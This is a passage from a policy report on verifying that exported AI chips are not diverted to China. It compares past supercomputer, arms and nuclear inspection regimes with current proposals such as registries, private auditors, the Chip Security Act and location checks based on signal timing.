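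Nvidia says it recently formed a committee to oversee trade compliance and national security risks. The committee's value will depend on whether its members can stop a sale and whether they share their findings with BIS and other suppliers. Companies rarely publish reports of their visits after delivery, so there is too little public evidence to judge how well these visits usually work. The clearest success by a seller is still the 2023 Thai order, which a hardware maker stopped by looking for the user before anything shipped.

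### What makes a check informative

Officers visiting a site benefit most from having a full inventory from someone other than the buyer. Commerce was right to ask Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, before visiting Megaspeed in June, although it isn't known whether the records arrived in time. It also asked for indirect sales, which matter because a server maker or distributor may have made the sale. Lenders are another possible source, and loan documents had already revealed the rack in Shanghai. Apex reportedly took a pledge over some of the assets of Megaspeed and other companies, and a careful lender would want to know exactly which machines secured its loan.

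Officers need access to machines and to records, including payments, customs declarations and access logs. They can also check a company's account of its ownership against its bank records. The June visit gave officials a chance to ask for such documents in person, but they haven't announced what they obtained.

Independence matters most in choosing which machines to inspect. Megaspeed is paying for its own census, but the result can still have value, since companies routinely pay the auditors who check their accounts. The law firm could make the census much more convincing by giving BIS the complete list of serial numbers and locations and letting BIS officers choose which machines to see. If Megaspeed chose the machines and published only a summary, outsiders would have little more than another statement from the company.

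Faster checks limit how much a dishonest buyer can acquire or move before anyone looks. At least five months passed between the start of the Commerce inquiry and the June 2025 visit. Megaspeed's affiliates imported $4.6 billion of hardware over about 32 months, an average of $144 million a month. At that rate, about $700 million of hardware would have arrived in five months. The real figure could be much higher or lower because large orders arrive unevenly.

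Repeat visits are necessary because a buyer can divert its servers the day after a perfect check. Malaysia's regular monitoring is a good start, and would be far more informative if officials compared the serial numbers on each visit with those from the previous one. Someone would then have to explain any missing server. The visits could be short if the buyer couldn't predict which servers the officials would ask to see.

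All of this is harder when the buyer, its servers and its suppliers are in different countries. Singaporean officials took part in the June 2025 visit, and Singapore's police had been investigating since February. But in 2026 the police decided they had insufficient evidence against the former chief executive over the server declarations, citing the limited information they had received from the United States and other jurisdictions. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

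## How has mandatory verification worked for supercomputers, arms and nuclear material?

From November 1997, Congress required the Commerce Department to inspect every fast computer sent to any of 50 countries. In the first year the department checked 104 of 390, including one of the 191 in China. Arms exporters usually have better access because the buyer agrees to inspections before delivery, but governments often do little when an inspection goes badly. Nuclear inspectors have a treaty right to enter and a declared inventory to check. The main weakness of the 1990s computer checks was that the buyer's government could refuse a visit, and it can also refuse visits to check AI servers.

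### Every fast computer

In 1996 the Clinton administration loosened its export controls on high-performance computers. It measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and sorted countries into four tiers by risk. The 50 countries in Computer Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt. Exporters could sell a computer of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer there without a license, and they decided for themselves whether the buyer was civilian. In 1997 several computers went without a license to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China.

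Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998. President Clinton signed it on November 18, 1997, despite two earlier veto threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997). Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer in that range to a Tier 3 country. If any reviewing agency objected in writing within ten days, the sale needed a license. Section 1213 also required Commerce to conduct a post-shipment verification of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to Tier 3, whether or not it had needed a license.

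GAO reported the first year's results in September 1999:

| Destination | Computers exported | Computers checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 14 other countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Outside China, Commerce checked just over half of the computers. The act set no deadline, so Commerce could still have checked many of the others later. But almost half of all the computers had gone to China, where it had made almost no progress.

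China refused to allow checks on the 105 computers that had arrived before June 1998, citing its sovereignty. That month the American and Chinese governments reached a nonbinding arrangement that allowed visits under certain conditions, one of which was a Chinese end-user certificate. American rules didn't yet require exporters to obtain one, so another 82 computers shipped after the arrangement couldn't be checked either. The United States was therefore partly to blame for those 82 missing checks. Commerce made the certificates compulsory only for computers shipped after February 11, 1999. It told GAO that asking to see computers without certificates would be futile and a poor use of its staff.

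### What the visits and the notices found

Commerce told Congress that all 104 checks had been favorable, but it left out its inspectors' most important finding, that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user in violation of the export rules. Commerce had counted that check as incomplete because it was still under investigation. Any agency that reports only completed checks can make the same mistake, since suspicious cases take longest to close.

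Officials making these visits had to record the computer's serial number and find out whether anyone had upgraded it, whether its use matched the stated purpose, and who had remote access to it and why. They also had to note whether security at the site seemed too strict for an ordinary business. But GAO testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000) concluded that the checks, as officials traditionally did them, confirmed where a computer was but not what it was used for.

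The advance notices probably achieved more than the visits, because agencies could act on a suspicion while the computer was still in the United States. Between February 1998 and March 1999, agencies reviewed 938 proposed exports and required a license for 101 of them, mostly because they suspected that the buyer had military or weapons connections. Commerce approved only 16 of those applications, denied 6 and returned 79 without action, which in effect blocked the sales unless the exporter reapplied successfully. Nine of the objections concerned buyers that had already received American computers without a license. An objection doesn't show that a buyer would have misused a computer, and some exporters sent a machine below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

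### When ordinary computers became supercomputers

In July 1999 the administration raised the license threshold for civilian buyers in Tier 3 from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS. Six months later the threshold for military buyers was due to rise from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS, along with the threshold for advance notices. Section 1213 still required Commerce to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS, including, for example, a 5,000-MTOPS computer that a Chinese military buyer could soon receive without a license or advance notice.

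Commerce warned that visits to every computer would soon be impossible because computers were getting faster and cheaper. GAO replied that the department had no analysis showing when that would happen and could not name any other check it had skipped because of the new duty. GAO's criticism of the evidence was fair, but Commerce was right that computers would keep getting faster and cheaper. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, roughly half a million times the old threshold, although the two measures count operations differently.

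In November 1999, GAO found that the president's report justifying the higher thresholds did not fully meet the act's requirements. The 2000 testimony added that officials had relied on manufacturers' forecasts of their next mass-produced processors instead of actual sales. Manufacturers that want looser controls have an interest in forecasting fast chips. Some members of Congress wanted tighter controls, and a House bill, the U.S. Congress' *Supercomputer Post-shipment Verification Act of 1999* (1999), proposed to stop computer exports to certain countries until the government had met the act's requirements. By the mid-2000s, possible legislation included repealing some of the computer controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*.

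Section 1213 remains in the US Code and still contains the figure of 2,000 MTOPS, according to PolicyRisk's *Post-shipment Verification of Export of High Performance Computers*. Section 743.2 of the EAR now requires exporters to report sales of fast computers to Tier 3 countries. The reporting threshold comes from BIS's control list, which the agency can update as computers improve. The threshold is measured in adjusted peak performance, while the AI chip rules use TPP.

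Section 743.2 of the eCFR, *High performance computers*, requires the exporter to give BIS the license number, the end user's name and contact details, the carrier, the air waybill number and the serial number of each machine by the end of the month after the export. For sales to China, the exporter must add the number of the Chinese end-user certificate. The exporter signs the report and sends it to the Commerce Department by courier. The section doesn't mention visits, but it gives BIS the serial numbers, which its analysts don't always obtain for other end-use checks.

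### Blue Lantern

The United States checks arms exports through two programs. One of them, the State Department's Blue Lantern, covers sales by private companies. Its officials may check a buyer before they approve a license, before shipment or after delivery. In the year to September 2025 the department started checks on more than 390 export authorizations or applications in 82 countries, up from 292 the year before, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. It closed more than 350 cases, and 27 percent of those were unfavorable.

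Refusal to cooperate was the most common reason for an unfavorable result, accounting for 55 of the roughly 95 cases. The State Department counts a refusal as unfavorable, but BIS would normally rate it "unverified", so the two agencies' figures are hard to compare. State's approach gives a buyer less to gain by refusing.

The share of unfavorable results has fallen, from more than 40 percent in 2019 and more than a third in 2024. This could reflect changes in which arms buyers are checked, rather than more honest buyers. The department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag possible checks, so a change in the list or in how officials choose among the matches can change the share. The department also did a third more checks in 2025, and may have reached less suspicious buyers. Regional figures are even less reliable. The unfavorable share for South and Central Asia rose from 17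 to 50 percent, but the region accounted for only 4 percent of the new checks, or about 16.

An unfavorable result can lead the department to deny a license, remove a company from it or refer the case to its compliance office. Blue Lantern has an advantage over most AI chip checks because officials can do the check while the buyer is still waiting for a license.

### Golden Sentry

The Defense Department's Golden Sentry program monitors weapons that the US government itself transfers to other governments. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency manages the program and obtains promises from the recipient before delivery about use, retransfer and security, according to its *Golden Sentry End Use Monitoring*. US officials at the embassy must make at least one routine check every quarter, usually during other work. For more sensitive items, such as some missiles and night vision devices, they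 must inspect the storage site and count the items by serial number every year.

GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes one official who found some night vision devices missing during a count, and another who always checked the seals on missile containers and inspected the missile itself if a seal was broken. Some officials couldn't reach storage sites because of fighting or because the host government limited access. Since 2022, the United States has let partners in dangerous areas count their own weapons and report the results, so it relies on the partners it is supposed to check.

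By February 2025 DSCA was tracking 158 possible violations, according to GAO. This is a count of incidents, so it can't be compared with Blue Lantern's 27 percent, which is a share of checks. Of the 53 investigations still open, 23 had reached the State Department more than three years earlier. In one closed case, an adversary had obtained American equipment that included an anti-tank missile. The tracker listed the missile's serial number, but the official responsible told GAO he had not investigated.

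State had reported only three violations to Congress since 2019. GAO examined 12 incidents involving 12 foreign partners and found that American officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those partners during the investigations. Some of those sales may have been justified, since several incidents were probably minor and the United States has other reasons to arm an ally. But a buyer that sees new sales approved during an investigation has little reason to fear the result. State did pause security assistance to one partner after confirming an unauthorized transfer.

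### A right written into the sale

Since November 2012, Switzerland has had a more direct way to get access. When it grants an arms export license, it can reserve the right to check on site that the buyer is keeping its promise not to reexport the weapons. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), which licenses the exports, had made 65 such inspections in 40 countries by the end of 2024, according to its *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial im Jahr 2024* (2025). In 2024 it inspected weapons in Bangladesh, Malta, Croatia, Serbia, Cyprus and India. It approved 1,914 export applications that year, so the inspections can cover only a small part of the trade. Germany adopted a similar system in 2015, in which governments outside the EU and NATO that buy certain weapons agree to possible visits in the end-use certificate.

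A written right to inspect doesn't guarantee access. When Swiss inspectors went to Jordan in February 2025, they could not examine some of the weapons and found "no trace" of others, according to Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors*. They confirmed slightly more than a third of what Switzerland had sold, Swissinfo reported separately. Jordan may have used up, lost or moved the rest, and the report doesn't establish that it sold them. Still, the inspectors could compare what they saw with Jordan's promise and a list of what it had bought, so the refusal is itself informative, and SECO can consider it when Jordan next applies.

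Swiss inspections may become rarer because Parliament has relaxed the law. Buyers no longer always have to promise to keep the weapons, and without that promise SECO has nothing to verify. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a national vote, which was due in September 2026 at the earliest.

### Forged and broken promises

Most published findings concern buyers who broke their promises, because forgery is harder to establish. Swissinfo has reported that SECO blacklisted a Polish company for breaching a Swiss export agreement, and that Swiss air pistols reached Moscow through an Indian company. In both cases the goods passed through a company that Switzerland had reason to trust at the time of sale, much as Gigabyte trusted its Malaysian customer.

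Blue Lantern comes closer to measuring forgery. In 9 cases in 2025, State could not confirm that the foreign party existed, and in 20 it could not confirm the order or receipt of the goods. If officials visit the named buyer and learn that it never placed the order, someone has probably used its name. Bad records could also explain some of these cases, and the published totals don't separate them from forgeries.

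### Counting uranium

Nuclear safeguards subject every declared facility to inspection, whether or not anyone is under suspicion, which the computer and arms programs mostly do not. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with what is in the building, measure a sample they choose, and use seals and cameras to detect movements between visits. They can also come at short notice.

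The system worked badly in Iraq before 1991, when inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared while it pursued a secret weapons program elsewhere. The IAEA then negotiated a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places, but only in countries that accept it. Inspectors also lose their treaty rights if a country leaves the treaty. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

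### What carries over to AI servers

The programs differ on five points that determine how much a check can achieve:

| | Right of access | Inventory | Number of items | Moving or faking an item | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers, 1998 | Needed the host government's consent | Exporters' reports | 390 in the first year | Movable; identified by serial number | Investigation under export law |
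| Blue Lantern | Needs cooperation, often while a license is pending | The license application | More than 390 checks started in 2025 | Varies by weapon | License denial, watch list, referral |
| Golden Sentry, sensitive items | Agreed before delivery | Serial numbers, counted yearly | Varies by country | Seals can reveal tampering | Possible loss of future transfers, seldom applied |
| Swiss inspections | Reserved in the license | Export records | 1,914 applications approved in 2024 | Varies by weapon | Future licenses, blacklisting |
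| Nuclear safeguards | Treaty right | Declared by the country and checked | Many tonnes, at declared sites | Movable, but hard to imitate when measured | Referral to the UN Security Council |
| AI servers | Needs consent from company and government | Sales records, incomplete after resale | Thousands at a single site | Movable; labels can be copied | Prosecution, license denial, Entity List |

The computer mandate shows that an exporting country should secure access before it ships. Congress could order Commerce to make the visits, but China could still refuse them. Where AI chips now need a license, BIS can ask for access before they ship. For servers that buyers received without a license in earlier years, it is in much the same position as Commerce was in 1998.

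Checking every item isn't practical for AI servers, because a single company may buy thousands of them. But when thousands are in one building, officers can check a random sample in a single visit. The 1998 requirement to visit every computer also treated one that officers could easily reach in Israel the same as one they couldn't reach in China.

A fixed threshold can also become outdated quickly. If chips keep improving and BIS leaves its 12 million TPP threshold for remote access unchanged, the November 2026 rule will apply to smaller and smaller sites until staff can't keep up. BIS can change the figure by regulation, so it avoids the problem Commerce had with a number written into a statute. But raising the threshold carries a risk, because a chip that becomes common can still be useful to a foreign military.

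Nuclear safeguards are the hardest to copy for AI chips. Governments accepted them in a treaty that also promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and no comparable treaty covers AI chips. Inspectors can learn something about how a country is using uranium by measuring its composition, but they can't learn who has logged in to a server by examining its hardware. Seals don't help much either, because technicians regularly open servers to replace parts, whereas a missile can stay in its container for years.

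Penalties could work better on companies than on arms buyers. When an allied army breaks its promises, the US government has to weigh the violation against a military relationship. It can cut off a data-center operator with much less diplomatic damage. But a large customer can become too valuable to punish, and a small one, unlike an army, can reopen under another name.

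## What do current proposals add, and which gaps would they close?

Most current proposals would help BIS find AI chips after delivery, whereas existing rules mostly make sellers investigate buyers before shipping. The proposal closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify that exported AI chips haven't gone to China. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defense bill, but Congress hadn't passed that bill. Researchers have also proposed a chip registry with random inspections, private auditors accredited by BIS, and compulsory checks on large buyers. Together these would make it much harder to move thousands of chips without anyone noticing, but hardly any would reveal who logs in to chips that stay where they are.

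### Checks on large buyers

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, suggests a new license or reporting requirement for high-volume exports. BIS would presume approval but attach conditions. For example, the exporter might have to visit the final user's site before or after shipment, have staff in the United States approve the sale, and contractually require the buyer to get a license before reselling. BIS could also review each buyer once and then allow unlimited sales to it. This would resemble the validated end-user program but require far fewer disclosures.

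A compulsory visit would probably have exposed ALX's Singaporean customer, which wasn't at its stated address. It would have been less useful against Aperia, which had real offices and staff. Any threshold also gives buyers a reason to split their orders to stay below it. BIS already forbids order splitting under one license exception for small shipments, but Fist and Grunewald concede that smugglers could ignore the ban.

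BIS hasn't adopted this proposal as such. Even in the five countries where the November 2026 rule requires a license for any quantity, the seller doesn't have to visit anyone.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, would apply the checks to intermediaries. Its paper *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* identifies 11 smuggling tactics, from the first purchase to transshipment. It proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require exporters to use preapproved logistics companies. BIS could then withdraw certification from a distributor that helps smugglers, but it would first have to find out about the help.

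### A registry and a lottery

Fist and Grunewald's main recommendation in 2023 was a registry. BIS cannot reliably tell where chips are supposed to be, so it would record each exported chip and its owner, and owners would report when they resold, destroyed or lost one. Every two weeks, BIS would pick some chips at random and tell their owners to submit them for inspection at short notice.

Officials might not need to travel to inspect a chip. The owner could mail it to the nearest office of the US Commercial Service, the Commerce Department's trade-promotion staff abroad. An official there would scan its identifier, check it for tampering with a high-resolution camera and return it within a day or two. If the deadline is short enough, an owner whose chips are in Shenzhen couldn't retrieve one in time to submit it.

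CNAS uses the same formula as for random site checks to calculate how many chips BIS would have to inspect. If 10,000 of a million exported chips are missing, about 230 inspections give a 90 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year. If the 10,000 chips stayed missing all year, the chance of detecting none of them would fall to 1 percent. Smugglers taking entire servers wouldn't change these odds, because BIS would draw individual chips from the whole list.

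With ten million chips on the list, the program would need about 4,600 inspections a year, two and a half times the number of end-use checks BIS did in fiscal year 2025. But each inspection would take staff less than ten minutes. CNAS estimated the annual cost at about $11 million, mostly salaries, and thought BIS could run a pilot for less than $1 million.

The mail-in scheme has practical problems. CNAS argued in 2023 that the disruption would be small because data centers already replace failed chips far more often than inspectors would ask for them. But technicians may find it harder to remove a single chip from a newer, dense, liquid-cooled Blackwell rack. An owner whose nearest office is across a border might also need an export permit from its own government to mail the chip.

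A bigger weakness is that a sample can only include chips on the list. A smuggler who buys chips inside the United States and ships them straight to China never registers them abroad. Hao Global made its first purchase that way. To cover this route, the registry would need to begin with the chipmaker's sales, including those within the United States.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposes the simpler step of requiring companies to notify BIS of every export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled chip. According to Grunewald and Fist, BIS could do this under its existing powers. If each notice listed serial numbers, Aperia would have had to send one for each of its 41 alleged sales. Those notices would have given BIS new buyers to investigate, and prosecutors could have charged any missing notice as a violation without having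 to prove where the servers went.

Smugglers wouldn't file notices, but the record would still help when a server was found in the wrong place, because BIS could immediately see who had last reported owning it. Gigabyte could trace the Shanghai rack through its own sales records, but only to the first buyer.

### Private auditors

BIS has eleven officers abroad, so another proposal would have buyers pay for inspections. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) paper by Grunewald and a co-author, proposes requiring importers of certain goods to hire a for-profit audit firm accredited by BIS. For AI chips, the requirement would most obviously apply to large foreign data centers. The auditors would be responsible for detecting diversion, through site visits and other methods, under BIS oversight. As of July 2026, no accreditation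 system existed, according to Avellar's IAPS guide, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

If auditors could examine tenant contracts, payments and access logs, they could find out that a Chinese company was using chips in Johor, which a signal or a serial number can't show. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British think tank BISI, warns that a company can pass an audit with non-functional copies of servers while the real ones are elsewhere. Auditors would be harder to fool if they made the machines run and prove their identities. Avellar adds that remote video inspections are cheaper than visits but easier to stage, since an operator could use AI to generate the footage.

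Because the importer pays the auditor, a firm that gives its clients failing audits may lose business to one that doesn't, and smugglers would look for the most lenient auditor. BIS could assign auditors instead of letting importers choose, and recheck some of their work. If BIS rechecked one audit in ten at random and always recognized a bad one, it would have a 41 percent chance of catching a firm that had passed five sites that were diverting chips. To deter this, losing accreditation would have to cost the firm more than those five clients were worth.

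Rewards for tips would recruit outsiders more cheaply. The 2025 CNAS paper recommends a program modeled on the one at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Penalties linked to that program have totaled at least $7 billion since 2011. Senators introduced a bill for a similar program for chip exports in April 2025. Tips started the Aperia investigation and led agents to Hao Global's warehouse. An employee may also know things that no audit would find, such as who actually uses the servers.

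### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a House version. A draft amendment from August 2025, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required each exported chip to have a mechanism for verifying its location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

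The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June for the defense bill is looser. The Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that enables reliable verification of whether a chip has illegally gone to China or another arms-embargoed country. The definition includes:

- periodic audits or inventories on site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from American companies, their subsidiaries or others that the Secretary considers reliable;
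- signals that measure how far the chip is from a trusted server; and
- any other method that the Secretary finds gives significant confidence.

An American cloud company might comply with the act by signing a statement, but Commerce would first have to determine that the company kept continuous and secure control of the chips. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The act's effect would depend heavily on those choices, because a signed statement from a trusted company provides very different assurance from a signal sent by a chip.

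The draft would also let Commerce record the location and current end user of each exported chip and require anyone in the supply chain to provide that information. This would give Commerce the legal basis for a registry without requiring it to create one. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a May estimate of the committee's version, put the cost to the government at $12 million through 2031. That is about what CNAS would spend on a registry and inspections in a single year, so the budget office presumably didn't expect Commerce to inspect thousands of chips.

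Several limits in the June draft matter for smuggling. It doesn't apply to chips in the United States, so a buyer like Hao Global could still collect chips that lack the mechanism there unless the chipmaker put it in all its products. The main requirement applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover servers already in foreign data centers until they moved. Commerce would have to study ways to detect whether anyone has illegally "accessed" a chip, but the mandatory mechanism would only have to detect physical diversion.

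Commerce would have 210 days after enactment to report to Congress on the mechanisms it planned to propose, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue a final rule. If the president signed the act on the last day of 2026, buyers might face no requirement until the end of 2027. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met.

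### Where the defense bill stands

The Senate included the act in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act concerns allied sales of chipmaking equipment. As of November 11, the Trump administration had worked with lawmakers on the measures but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

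On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed, agreed to include them in the final package. Eastland reports this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the bills had changed very little. Negotiators had not yet released the text, so the law could still differ in its details from the June draft. Both chambers must still pass the package, and the president must sign it. Enactment is likely because Congress has passed the defense bill every year for half a century, and the bills have apparently made it through negotiations, the stage at which lawmakers dropped a similar chip measure in 2025.

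### Timing a signal

Remote post-shipment verification has attracted the most attention of any proposed mechanism. A computer checks that a chip is roughly where it should be, without a visit from an officer. Modern AI chips can already prove their identity with a secret cryptographic key inside the processor. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a scheme in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

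Suppose that a landmark in Singapore sends a message to a chip in Johor and the signed reply arrives 10 milliseconds later. In that time the signal has gone there and back, and no signal travels faster than light, at 299,792 kilometers a second. The chip can therefore be no farther away than:

299,792 × 0.010 ÷ 2 ≈ 1,499 kilometers

The Johor chip isn't in China, because even Hainan, the country's southern island province, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, farther than the reply time allows. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. The test assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, so a smuggler can't pass it by using a faster connection. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fiber, so the chip is probably much closer to Singapore than the calculated maximum distance.

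An operator can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than light allows, so the method is hard to cheat but can only rule places out. If a reply from a chip in Johor took 30 milliseconds because of a poor connection, the limit would be about 4,500 kilometers, which includes much of China. The time the chip needs to sign its reply also makes it look farther away. Landmarks therefore have to be near the data centers, and the software has to be fast.

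IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The estimate of less than $1 million is plausible only if the landmarks use existing servers, as a demonstration on H100s did with Google's cloud. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the price of the chips.

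A reply shows that a particular chip is within a certain distance of the landmark at that moment, but not who owns it, who has rented it or what it is computing. An unplugged chip in a crate or warehouse can't reply, and many smuggled chips leave the declared route before anyone plugs them in. BIS would have to treat prolonged silence as a warning sign. But chips also go silent when they fail or when a bank or government agency keeps them off the internet, and someone would have to visit to tell the difference. Avellar suggests using signals as the first check, with video or site inspections when something looks wrong.

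The system also can't recover a chip, and a buyer in Shenzhen who keeps one off the internet could go on using it. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced processor to confirm that it has a license to operate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That would address chips kept offline, but only by giving someone the power to withhold permission, which is what Nvidia objects to most.

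### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia has publicly said that chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that customers abroad must be able to trust them. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of its products, and a buyer in Jakarta or Riyadh might not like chips that report to an American agency's server either. If enough customers turned to Huawei, the United States would lose sales and its ability to track where the chips are.

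*The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, argues that the text explicitly forbids features such as kill switches. The June draft is slightly weaker. Under it, nothing in the act may be read as directing the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence or anything else that meaningfully undermines a chip's security. But the draft leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged, so it wouldn't prevent a kill switch from being required under another law. The defense is more convincing about location signals, which expose only an approximate distance and need no access to the customer's data.

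The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that tracking could make the chips less secure. The worry is reasonable because attackers can target any code that communicates with an outside server, but the risk depends on the design. A chip that only signs a short message gives attackers much less to exploit than one that reports detailed activity. The draft act would require Commerce to study new vulnerabilities before imposing stronger mechanisms, and it doesn't mandate any physical change to the hardware.

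The claim that the technology might not work has become less credible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster, the lawmaker, says Nvidia staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could of course track the chips. Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

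On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialize in AI to use its Fleet Intelligence software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool verifies which chips a company has and where they are, for Commerce Department audits, and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. For comparison, the value of Megaspeed's imports alone would have bought about 131,000 H100s. Nvidia's move shows that tracking is feasible for cooperative customers, but not yet that the software can withstand tampering or that companies outside the specialist cloud business will have to install it.

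Location signals could also test Nvidia's claim that diversion is negligible, at least for chips that should be online, by allowing a count of those that don't respond or are far from where they should be.

### What host governments can add

Malaysia has the most developed plans of any host country. Since July 2025, it has required a permit for the reexport, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips, according to The Business Times. Imports still need no permit.

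Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. No published text specifies the reporting frequency or the penalties. Import reports would give inspectors the starting inventory they lack, and power figures could show large changes between visits. A data center with 1,000 eight-GPU H100 servers should use around 10 megawatts before cooling at full load. If it steadily used 4, most of the servers would be idle or many would be missing, and officials would know to inspect that site. Power figures can't reveal 20 missing servers in 1,000 or distinguish a Malaysian customer's work from a Chinese one's.

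The minister has asked Nvidia to share its Malaysian customer records, which would help officials identify false buyers. They could compare what each company told Nvidia about itself with what it declared to Malaysian customs. They couldn't rely on Nvidia alone, though, because Gigabyte and other server makers hold the records of many final sales.

Malaysia doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but it has told data centers that use chips of five nanometers or below to follow the November BIS rule, according to The Rakyat Post. Nvidia's older A100 is a seven-nanometer chip, so the instruction apparently doesn't cover it, although US rules do. Malaysia has a strong incentive to cooperate because Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to Malaysia and three neighboring countries.

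CNAS's 2023 paper recommended that the United States encourage India, Taiwan, the UAE, Vietnam and five other countries to run their own end-user checks, with training from BIS. Local inspectors speak the language and have legal powers that American officers lack abroad, but they may be reluctant to embarrass a large investor.

### Three failures

The table rates each proposal against the three ways in which controls fail. The ratings assume that whoever runs the scheme does it competently.

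| Proposal | False buyer | Later movement | Remote use by a barred customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory checks on large purchases (CNAS, CSIS) | Strong against shell companies, weak against real ones with hidden owners | Weak, since it relies on contracts | Only if the seller also checks tenants |
| Resale reports and a registry (CNAS) | Weak; the owner supplies the facts | Shows the last declared owner when a server turns up | None |
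| Random inspection (CNAS) | Exposes a buyer that no longer has the chips | Strong for large losses, if the chips are on the list | None |
| Private audits (IAPS) | Strong if the audit comes before delivery | Strong at audited sites, unless the host stages the visit | Possible, if auditors see contracts and logs |
| Timed signals (Chip Security Act) | Weak before the chips are switched on | Strong for chips that are online | None |
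| Import and power disclosure (Malaysia) | Modest, through comparison with customs records | Large losses only | None |

The AI Overwatch Act also addresses remote use, with provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centers. A clear statute could remove the doubt about whether BIS can regulate remote access. Nvidia says it supports legislation that would give the November rule explicit authority. Even with that authority, auditors or BIS officers would still have to read the logs to identify the tenants.

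### Consent abroad or a condition of sale?

Washington can make most of these proposals a condition of sale. A seller can refuse to ship until the buyer signs an end-use statement, agrees to report resales, installs location software and accepts an auditor of BIS's choosing. BIS can write the same terms into a license, and the Chip Security Act would let it require verification even for sales that need no license. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that BIS could also reward compliance by applying looser limits to chips with security features than to chips that are easy to smuggle. The June draft similarly asks Commerce to recommend more flexible export rules for chips with these mechanisms.

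American inspections on foreign soil need the host government's tolerance even if the buyer has agreed to them, as China's 2007 ban on unapproved visits showed. Mailing a chip to an American office avoids the visit, but a government could forbid that too. Private auditors, especially local firms, may get access more easily than American officials, although a government could treat them as foreign agents. A signal sent over the internet needs the least cooperation, but a country could ban it under data laws, and the June draft tells Commerce to work out how its rules would apply in countries with such laws. Malaysia's permits and disclosures depend entirely on its own government.

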